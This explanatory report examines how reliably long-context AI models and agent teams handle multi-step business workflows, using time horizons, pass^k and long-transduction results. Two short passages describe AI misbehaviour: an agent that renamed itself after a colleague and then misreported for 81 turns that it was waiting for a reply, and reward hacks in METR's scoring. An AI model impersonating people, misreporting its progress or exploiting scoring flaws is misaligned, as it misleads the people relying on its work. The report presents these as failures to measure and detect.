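# How reliably long-context models and teams of AI agents carry out multi-step business tasks

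## What long context, agent teams and reliability mean

Companies want AI systems to carry out whole workflows instead of answering single questions. A workflow can have tens or thousands of steps, many of which depend on what earlier steps found or changed. Developers offer two ways to handle that much work. Long-context models can read a very large amount of text at once. Agent teams divide the job among several copies of a model or several different models.

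A manufacturer wants to add a new supplier, which has emailed its details and a signed contract. A clerk has to find the tax number, bank account and payment terms in these documents, check whether the finance system already lists the firm, create a record, and follow the company's rule that the finance director must approve any contract above €50,000. The clerk then activates the record and replies to the supplier. None of this is hard, but a mistake in the bank account number can go unnoticed until the first payment is sent to the wrong account.

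### One agent at work

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the most text, in tokens, that a model can consider at once. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages or more, so a million-token window holds about 2,500 pages. The supplier's emails and contract would fit in that window many times over.

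An agent is a model that runs in a loop, in which it chooses an action, uses a tool, reads the result and continues. Tools let it open the finance system, which a model cannot do by itself. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop formally. The agent picks its next action based on the history so far, the environment returns an observation, and the system adds both to the history. The history therefore grows at every turn, and a long job can fill the context window even when the documents are short.

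The harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits. The one developers can rent through OpenAI's *Agents API*, for instance, runs commands in an isolated computer, connects to outside data, summarizes earlier work, delegates subtasks and resumes a session where it stopped. A test score measures the model and the harness together. Anthropic says earlier Claude models needed an elaborate helper harness to play Pokémon, while Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, finished the game from screenshots alone.

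When the history nears the limit of the window, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool outputs. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance appears only later. For example, a summary written in May might leave out a seemingly trivial line in the supplier's first email about a new bank account from 1 July. Gentler options are to delete only old tool results or to have the agent keep notes in a file outside the window.

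Models recall information less accurately as the text in the context window grows, and the decline can start well before the window is full. Engineers call this context rot. Anthropic gives two reasons for it. The transformer, the design behind these models, relates every token to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. Models also see more short texts than long ones in training. The loss is gradual, and its size varies by model.

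How many steps make a task long? Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that no single count will do. They call a task long-horizon when its result depends on retaining state, respecting dependencies or recovering from errors over repeated interactions. Adding a supplier qualifies even at thirty steps, since the payment terms found near the start matter again near the end. (A different yardstick, the time horizon, expresses length as the working time a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.)

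A side effect is a change that an action makes beyond what the tool's reply shows. For example, creating a supplier record might also add the supplier to next week's payment run, though the reply reads only "record created". A silent error is one that neither the agent nor the software reports, so the agent keeps working as if nothing were wrong. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. No tool failed, but the agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

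### Ways to arrange a team

In an agent team, several agents work on one job in separate contexts and exchange messages or files. Kim and colleagues distinguish four types of team by who can send messages to whom.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | The supplier job |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nobody; a final step collects the outputs | Three agents each process the file alone, and a program joins their reports |
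| Centralized | A lead agent and its helpers | The lead sends one helper to the contract and another to the finance system, then combines their findings |
| Decentralized | All agents with one another | The agents compare readings of the contract over several rounds until they agree |
| Hybrid | The lead with its helpers, and some helpers directly | As in the centralized team, but the contract reader can also query the finance agent |

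A team's reliability depends heavily on how it combines its agents' outputs. In Kim and colleagues' teams of independent agents, the collecting step joined the outputs without comparing them, so one agent's mistake passed straight into the result. A lead agent can catch such a mistake, but it also becomes a bottleneck.

A fair test also needs a single-agent baseline, meaning one agent with the same job, tools and budget as the team. Without it, a team may do better only because it had a larger budget. Kim and colleagues gave the single agent extra rounds of reasoning to make up for the team's parallel work, and whether the team or the single agent did better varied greatly with the task.

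Commercial products mix these designs and use their own names for them. In Claude Code, a subagent reports only to the agent that started it, so the team is centralized. Anthropic's "agent teams" are closer to the hybrid design, in which a lead assigns work and teammates message each other and claim jobs from a shared list. A job can't be claimed until the jobs it depends on are complete. Developers can also write the plan into a fixed script, so that no model decides turn by turn who does what.

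### What each means should achieve

Long context is meant to keep all the material for a task available to the model. If the contract, the emails and every reply from the finance system fit in one window, nobody has to decide in advance which clause will matter or risk losing it in a summary. Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks and improves its work using its own notes.

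Teams of agents are meant to work faster, because the agents run in parallel, and to keep each agent's context uncluttered, because each starts fresh with only its own part of the job. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide for developers names both benefits. Osmani (2026) writes in *Claude Code Swarms* that a single agent gets perhaps 60% of the way through a complicated change to a program before it starts mixing details from step 2 into step 5. The 60% figure is an impression from practice, but the failure described fits context rot.

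Separate contexts have a drawback that Kim and colleagues call a coordination tax: each agent has to compress what it knows into messages. According to Anthropic, a helper may use tens of thousands of tokens on its part of the task and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. Teams therefore share the weakness of compaction, but at the handover between agents, where the helper that read the contract may leave out a clause that the finance agent needs.

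OpenAI recommends using one agent when each step depends directly on the previous one or when agents would compete to change the same records, and Anthropic gives similar guidance. Business workflows tend to include both steps that can run in parallel and steps that must wait for others. For example, one agent can read the contract while another searches the finance system, but nobody can activate the supplier before the director has approved it.

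### Average success and repeated success

The usual score for an agent is pass@1, the share of tasks it solves on a single attempt. A company that runs the same process every week also needs to know whether the agent can repeat a success. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") in *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on serving simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. pass^k is the chance that all k separate attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks.

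If p is an agent's chance of success on a particular task, pass@1 is the average of p over all tasks, and pass^k is the average of p^k. The two can differ greatly. Suppose half of all suppliers are foreign, and agent A always succeeds with domestic suppliers and always fails with foreign ones, while agent B has an even chance with every supplier. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. A's pass^8 is also 50%, because it succeeds with domestic suppliers on all eight attempts. B's pass^8 is one half to the eighth power, or about 0.4%. Any other agent with a pass@1 of 50% has a pass^8 between these two values.

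Nobody knows p, so testers estimate it from repeated trials. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials at a task, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to pick k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k trials from all n. With six successes in eight trials, the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Squaring the 75% success rate would give 56%, and this method slightly overestimates pass^2 on average.

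*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by pass@1, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. Agent A would score 1 and agent B 0.25. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also uses τ-bench, because its long dialogues make it possible to measure consistency and how errors build up over many turns.

Agent A is usually the better choice, since the company can learn to send foreign suppliers to a clerk. But B is better for checkable tasks, where a program can test the result quickly and decisively. The relevant measure for these tasks is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With eight attempts, B reaches 99.6%, while A stays at 50% however often it tries. The attempts must leave nothing behind, though, because eight tries at creating a supplier in the live finance system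 could leave eight suppliers.

When τ-bench measures pass^k, the request and the database stay the same across trials, and only the wording that the models produce varies. The metric therefore does not measure the chance of getting eight different suppliers right. If the suppliers arrive at random, that chance is 0.4% for both agent A and agent B.

### How errors compound

The same multiplication applies to the steps within a single run. If a task requires all n steps to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time.

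| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| *Needed for 95% overall* | *99.5%* | *99.95%* | *99.995%* |

The last row shows that to finish 100 steps with 95% success, an agent can average no more than about one error in 2,000 steps. Keeping that success rate on a task ten times longer requires an error rate ten times lower. Real runs break the conditions behind the formula, so this arithmetic does not prove that long automation cannot work, though people often quote it as proof.

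Agents can notice and repair their errors. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but fixes 95% of its mistakes before they do harm, only one step in 2,000 stays wrong, and a 100-step task succeeds about 95% of the time. Repair can therefore have the same effect as a twentyfold cut in the error rate. The evidence from failed runs is not encouraging. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample excludes runs that agents rescued, these figures don't measure how often repair works.

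Repair also makes runs longer. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Each retry is another chance to do damage. Ordinary software avoids duplicate payments by giving each request a key and ignoring later requests with the same key. An agent writes a new request each time, so a retry may differ from the original and the check may miss the duplicate.

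Steps also differ in difficulty. Copying a tax number is easy, while deciding whether a liability clause breaks company policy is hard. Suppose 98 of 100 steps never fail and the other two fail half the time. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but the task succeeds only 25% of the time, which is worse than the formula's 37%. These failures are much easier to fix, though, because a person only has to check those two steps.

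Finally, errors are correlated. An agent that opens the wrong supplier's file at the start will get nearly everything after that wrong. If 1% of runs go wrong from beginning to end and the rest are flawless, the success rate is again 99% per step, but it is also 99% for whole tasks. An average of 99% per step over 100 steps is compatible with any overall success rate from 0% to 99%. The formula is a reasonable warning that longer tasks can fail more often, but only complete runs show how often an agent finishes the job. Correlation also matters for teams, since a second copy of the same model may misread a clause in the same way as the copy it is checking.

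### The products of late 2026

Context windows of about a million tokens are now standard. Anthropic's *Models overview*, as of October 2026, lists that size for every current model, including the cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for the model's answer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) model card lists up to one million.

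Built-in teams are newer and less mature. Anthropic still labels its agent teams experimental and keeps them off by default. OpenAI's version is in beta, and the company recommends three subagents at a time for most work, though it sets no fixed limit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, from November 2026, describes a lead agent that coordinated hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand, in the company's own tests.

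The same page gives scores for AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, a fast improvement on Claude Fable 5.1's 31.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%. But pass@1 is least informative about repeated runs when the average is near one half. A model with such a score might complete the same half of the workflows every time, which a company can build a process around, or a different half each day, which is much less useful.

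## How long a task models can finish: METR's time horizon and repeated runs

A company using an AI agent wants to know whether it will finish a two-hour job as dependably as a ten-minute one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how success falls as tasks get longer and summarizes each model's results in one number, the time horizon. The figure usually quoted is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Few businesses would accept that success rate, and the figure comes mostly from software tasks.

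### From human working time to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates.

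The model then attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens. A program scores each run, and METR's staff look for reward hacks, meaning runs that pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to relate the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If p is the chance of success, t the length of the task and h the 50% horizon, the curve is:

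log(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

The slope β sets how fast a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β in the original study at roughly 0.6, so each doubling raised the odds of failure by about 80%. With that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 24 minutes.

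The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and an agent that succeeds usually needs only a fraction of the time a person would need. METR treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task. By the same rule, entering 1,000 suppliers is a short task done many times. The relevant part of the curve is therefore the success rate on short tasks, which a company needs to be far above 50%.

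METR finds that real models fall between agent A, which always solves the same half of its tasks, and agent B, which has an even chance on each. GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If those proportions held over eight attempts, its pass^8 would be roughly one third, much closer to agent A's than to agent B's.

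### The November 2026 update

In January 2026, METR announced a larger task suite but wrote that even this one had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). In May it added a warning that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reports results on new, harder tasks. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks where a program can check the answer, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, Bloom and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months, or a little more than a threefold increase per year.

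Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization. They are also improving on work that is hard to score, but from a much lower level. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

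A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, so it works best where a program can recognize success quickly. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check. In the supplier job, a program can immediately check the bank account number against the contract, but it might take a year to find out whether the company should have accepted those payment terms.

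### Success rates below the horizon

How much of a 27-hour horizon could a company rely on? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work it out. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Success then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

S = 0.5^(t/h)

Here S is the chance of success and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Ord reasons that a task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, so this is the compounding formula again with minutes in place of steps. With h = 27 hours, the formula predicts 80% success at about 8.7 hours and 99% at about 23 minutes.

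METR's 80% horizons have been much shorter than Ord's half-life model predicts. His formula puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues found about a fifth. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, which is about one fourteenth as long. The half-life model would have predicted 4.7 hours at 80%. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, and two days later Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours. Even with that lower figure, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours.

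Hamilton (2026) reanalyzed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on:

S = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

This is Ord's formula if κ is 1. A κ below 1 means the failure rate falls over the course of a task. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of agents' costs, lists Hamilton's estimates of κ as about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people.

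Ord accepted the correction. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* explains that agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. This pattern could arise even if agents don't become more careful as they work. If some tasks of every length are nearly impossible for a model and others are easy, success drops quickly at first and then levels off. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third, which fits that explanation.

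The choice of curve makes an enormous difference at high success rates. Each curve in this table passes through 50% at 27 hours.

| Curve | 80% success at | 99% success at |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Logistic, average slope in 2025 (β = 0.6) | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| Logistic, slope implied by Claude Opus 4.6's February figures | 2 hours | 16 seconds |

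The numbers in the last column are extrapolated, and none is reliable enough to plan around on its own. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects a 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the others.

Even the 80% figures depend on the curve METR fits to the results. METR (2026) explains that a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the logistic curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Claude Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon would be about eight hours and its 80% horizon about two hours, a ratio not far from that of Ord's half-life model. Part of the gap between that model and METR's figures may therefore come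 from METR's choice of curve.

Human time is also an uneven measure of task difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Many clerical jobs take between 2 and 30 minutes, and if the same holds for them, their length is a poor guide to which ones an agent will get wrong.

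### Repeated runs on longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, studied task length and repeated runs together. They gave 396 tasks to ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and ran each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. The tasks cover software, web research and document processing, with 33 tasks per field in each of four length groups. The document tasks resemble office work. For example, a medium-length task requires merging tables that have different date formats and duplicate rows, and a long one requires looking for contradictions between policy documents.

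The researchers proposed four metrics. The reliability decay curve shows how pass^k falls with task length, although the published curves plot pass@1. The graceful degradation score gives partial credit for the subtasks an agent completes, weighted by importance. The variance amplification factor compares the spread of results on long and short tasks, and the meltdown onset point is the step at which an agent's tool use becomes disorganized.

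Average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. The partial-credit scores show how much the decline depended on the field:

| Field | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

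Performance on document processing barely declined, probably because these tasks take people a long time but require few steps from an agent. People read slowly, while a model can take in a whole file in one step. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. For a company, the number of actions in a process that depend on earlier ones may be a better warning sign than the hours its staff spend on it.

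Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than it would if errors were independent. They treat a long task as four times as long as a short one, but by their own definitions it is at least six times as long. For Qwen3 30B, a fourfold difference predicts 33% success and a sixfold difference predicts 19%, while the model achieved 22%. The best models declined far more slowly than a constant failure rate implies, which supports Ord's later view. DeepSeek V3 went from 92.9% on the shortest tasks to 79.8% on tasks at least 24 times as long, where Ord's original formula would predict 17% at most.

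Some models' rankings changed as the tasks grew longer. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks, at 75.8% and 74.7%, but on the longest ones Llama scored 54.5% and Qwen3 34.3%. Mistral Small 3.2 rose from eighth to fifth. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first to fourth, though the top four were within two points of each other on short tasks. A company that chooses a model by testing it on five-minute tasks could easily pick the wrong one for two-hour jobs.

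Two of the new metrics are less informative than they seem. One is the variance amplification factor, which rises automatically when a strong model's success rate falls toward 50%. This is because the variance of pass-or-fail results is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and it peaks at 50%. GLM-4.5 Air's average success rate fell from 91% to 73%, and those two averages alone give a factor of 2.35, close to the reported 2.37. The best models had the highest factors, and the researchers advise buyers to prefer a high value.

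The meltdown metric measures the variety of tools in an agent's last five calls. An agent must use at least four different tools in that window to cross the threshold, as it might when listing a folder, reading a file, editing it and running the tests. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the highest meltdown rates on the longest tasks, 19% and 13%, while also earning the best partial-credit scores. The researchers attribute this to ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control. But some of these "meltdowns" may be competent work, and the metric would miss an agent stuck repeating one call.

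The second harness gave agents a notepad whose contents reappeared at every turn. It never measurably improved the partial-credit score on long tasks, and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.14 points lower with it. But each run had a budget of only 120,000 input tokens, and the notes used part of it. The result may not apply to a model with a million-token window, and all ten models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

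### Objections to the time horizon

METR's tasks are mostly about software, as critics point out and METR acknowledges. METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but the horizons themselves differ, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model with a 27-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of minutes in some other kind of office work.

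The tasks are also unusually tidy. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and they rarely involve other people. METR acknowledges that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. One study listed in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that had passed the automatic tests.

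Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's time horizon with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios suggest that anyone who applies the chart directly to everyday work will expect far too much. They don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the extrapolation uses models' scores on a general capability index.

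Another objection is that there are few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original chart, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet received a horizon of 59 minutes because it solved none lasting two to four hours.

 

The problem persisted as models improved. Cotra, who works at METR, counts only 19 tasks longer than eight hours in the early 2026 suite, and the human completion times for many of them are estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once but only four reliably.

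The margins of error are wide because there are so few long tasks. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR first estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) acknowledges that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. The larger suite narrowed the interval to between 2.7 and 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

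The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis handles the time people take to complete tasks. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could also be wrong, but this has not been tested.

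### Applying the figures to business work

A company comparing its own jobs with METR's should use the time a capable newcomer would need, because METR's professionals start each task with little background. An experienced clerk already knows the finance system and the approval rules, so a supplier entry that takes the clerk 20 minutes might take a new temp an hour. For an hour-long task, Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would imply about one failure in five, even if office work were as tidy as METR's software tasks.

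Cotra argues that very few tasks are intrinsically a year long, because people can divide most big projects into parts that take days or weeks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, they could take on longer projects by having some agents act as managers and assign the parts to others. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly that no one needs to understand the whole might take two months.

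Khanal and colleagues also recommend dividing long tasks, and estimate that doing so could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% to the 92.9% it achieves on short ones. That estimate holds only if one failed part doesn't make the whole task fail. If a task has five parts that must all succeed, and each succeeds 92.9% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 69% of the time, less often than when the agent attempts it in one go. Dividing a task helps when a program or a person can check each part and have the agent redo it if necessary before starting the next.

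## Accuracy as the input grows: the long-transduction test

In Khanal and colleagues' experiment, longer document tasks were hardly more difficult than shorter ones, probably because a model can read a whole file in one step. But it may still mishandle many of the file's lines. Suppose the manufacturer has to reformat 1,000 supplier records to move them into a new finance system. The list fits easily in a million-token window, yet the job is done only when all 1,000 records are correct and in the right place.

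Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg introduced a test of this kind of work, called Long-Transduction, in *Staying on Task* (September 2026). Transduction means turning one sequence into another. The model reads a record, makes a simple change, writes the result and goes on to the next, sometimes for thousands of records in a single answer.

### How the test works

The test has four types of task: solving short sums, sorting lists of identifiers, replacing codes with words from a dictionary, and transforming a table. Each type has four levels of difficulty. For example, a sum has 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, and the dictionary has 8, 32, 128 or 256 entries.

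In the paper's sorting example, record 1 is the list c0a8e1d2, a1b2c3d4, b1c2d3e4 and record 2 is f0e1d2c3, 01234567. The model should return a1b2c3d4, b1c2d3e4, c0a8e1d2 for record 1 and 01234567, f0e1d2c3 for record 2. A program marks a record as correct only if the model's list matches the expected list exactly.

The researchers present the same records in three formats:

- **Numbered and in order.** Each record has a number, which the model repeats in its output.
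- **Numbered and shuffled.** Record 2 might come before record 1, and the model has to put them back in order.
- **In order without numbers.** The model has to keep track of its place by itself.

If the model skips record 1 in a numbered list, it loses one point. If it skips record 1 in an unnumbered list, its first line is 01234567, f0e1d2c3. That line is correctly sorted, but the program compares it with record 1 and marks it wrong, and every later line is off by one as well. (Tables have no such numbering, so there the researchers vary the kind of transformation instead.)

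The documents come in six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, split about evenly between input and the output the model has to write. Willette and colleagues used five documents for every combination of task, format, difficulty and length, or 1,440 documents per model. Covering every combination lets them change one factor while averaging over the others.

The long-transduction test covered eight open-weight models with reasoning switched off. Seven completed the whole test, but Olmo 3.1 could only handle documents of up to 32,000 tokens. The paper gives no scores for closed models because in pilot runs they often declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification.

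### What length, format and difficulty cost

Average accuracy fell by 62.8% from the shortest documents to the longest, by 39.9% from the easiest records to the hardest, and by 36.5% when the format changed. These are relative declines, so a fall from 80% to 40% would count as 50%. They also depend on how much each factor varied, and length varied 32-fold.

| Model | Records correct at 4,000 tokens | Records correct at 128,000 tokens | Flawless documents at 128,000 tokens |
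|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.9% | 55.4% | 41 of 240 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 88.3% | 44.1% | 11 of 240 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.1% | 13.8% | 0 of 240 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 71.9% | 3.6% | 0 of 240 |

The share of correct records fell as documents grew longer, which is worse than ordinary compounding. If the model made errors at a constant rate, longer documents would have more errors in total, but the share of correct records would stay the same. Because the test lengthens the input and output together, it can't show which contributes more to the decline.

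The errors also vary greatly by task. DeepSeek got 45% of records wrong but still produced 41 flawless documents, because some tasks stayed easy. If the errors had been random, it would almost certainly have produced none, since each document has hundreds of records or more. At the greatest length, it got 96.1% of the sums right but only 26.2% of the table cells, so a company would learn little from the average of the two.

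Removing the record numbers reduced accuracy by 16.2% in arithmetic, 64.3% in sorting and 66.4% in dictionary lookup. Arithmetic may have suffered less because its output repeats each sum before the answer, which gives the model something to match against the input. Models did better on shuffled records with numbers than on ordered records without them.

Some of that loss comes from the scoring, because a single skipped line makes every later line wrong. But a shifted list is a real failure in business, because it would give each supplier its neighbor's bank account.

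Such a failure can be hard to spot. In the unnumbered sorting task, models wrote a properly sorted list much more often than they wrote the right list for that line. They were still sorting but had lost their place in the input, so a check that only tested whether each line was sorted would have passed many wrong lines.

This test measured what models do in one long pass. It did not let them reason, run code or go back over their work, all of which real agents can do. The best current models may also do much better.

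### Finding one fact and using all of them

The first popular long-context tests hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long text and had the model find it. Liu and colleagues' *Lost in the Middle* (2024) showed that models use facts in the middle of the input least well. RULER, a set of tests from the same year, added multiple needles, chains of references to follow and words to count. Willette and colleagues point out that even RULER only requires answers that are short compared with the input. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) lists other studies in which irrelevant sentences reduced accuracy, or length alone did, even when the extra text was blank space.

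Finding one fact in a long text is easier than using the whole text, because the answer is in one place. The model can ignore everything else, and errors elsewhere do no harm. To count how many of 1,000 suppliers have no tax number, the model must check every record, and a mistake on any of them can make the count wrong.

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested the simplest form of this problem. They asked models to count a row of identical items, and lengthened the row until the exact answer was no longer the usual one. Across 205 models, the median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89 and Claude Fable 5 reached 317. The median model reached its limit after using 0.045% of its context window.

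Reasoning didn't help on average. In 77 pairs of the same model with reasoning on and off, the median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan's explanation is that written reasoning, like a notepad, can hold a running value if the model can tie each note to a recognizable spot in the input, and identical items offer no such spot. The same three models they tested on other long tasks did far better when they could write down the running value. This fits the benefit of record numbers in the long-transduction test, since a number gives the model a spot to return to.

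Dai and Fan's result makes it risky to infer from a good needle score that a model has taken every line into account. But they don't show that a model has to count well to do long jobs, and counting identical items is an odd task that a one-line program would do perfectly.

Scores for leading models show a similar gap. In GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI, the input is a long list of links between nodes in a network. The simpler questions have the model find every node that links directly to a given node. The harder ones have it follow links outward for several steps. The F1 score combines how many of the model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. Agentpedia, a third-party site, gives these figures for inputs of up to a million tokens, from the system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026:

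| Model | Several steps, 256,000 tokens | Several steps, 1 million tokens | Direct links, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | – |

On GraphWalks at a million tokens, Mythos 5 found direct links almost perfectly and earned about 80% of the available score when it had to follow links for several steps. This is still a strong result, and it suggests that leading models are well ahead of the open-weight models in the long-transduction test, although the two tests can't be compared directly because GraphWalks needs only a short answer.

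Newer scores of this kind are scarce. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, lists only one test under long context, ProgramBench. Anthropic's benchmark table for Claude Fable 5.2, published in November, has no long-context test.

### When a model's own mistakes stay in view

An agent's context contains its documents and its own earlier answers, some of which are wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these errors cause new ones.

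Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On every turn, the model was given one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, Qwen3 32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If a model were right 99% of the time on every turn, it would take 69 turns for more than half of its runs to contain a mistake.

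Models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, but they made more errors when they had to do both while keeping a running total.

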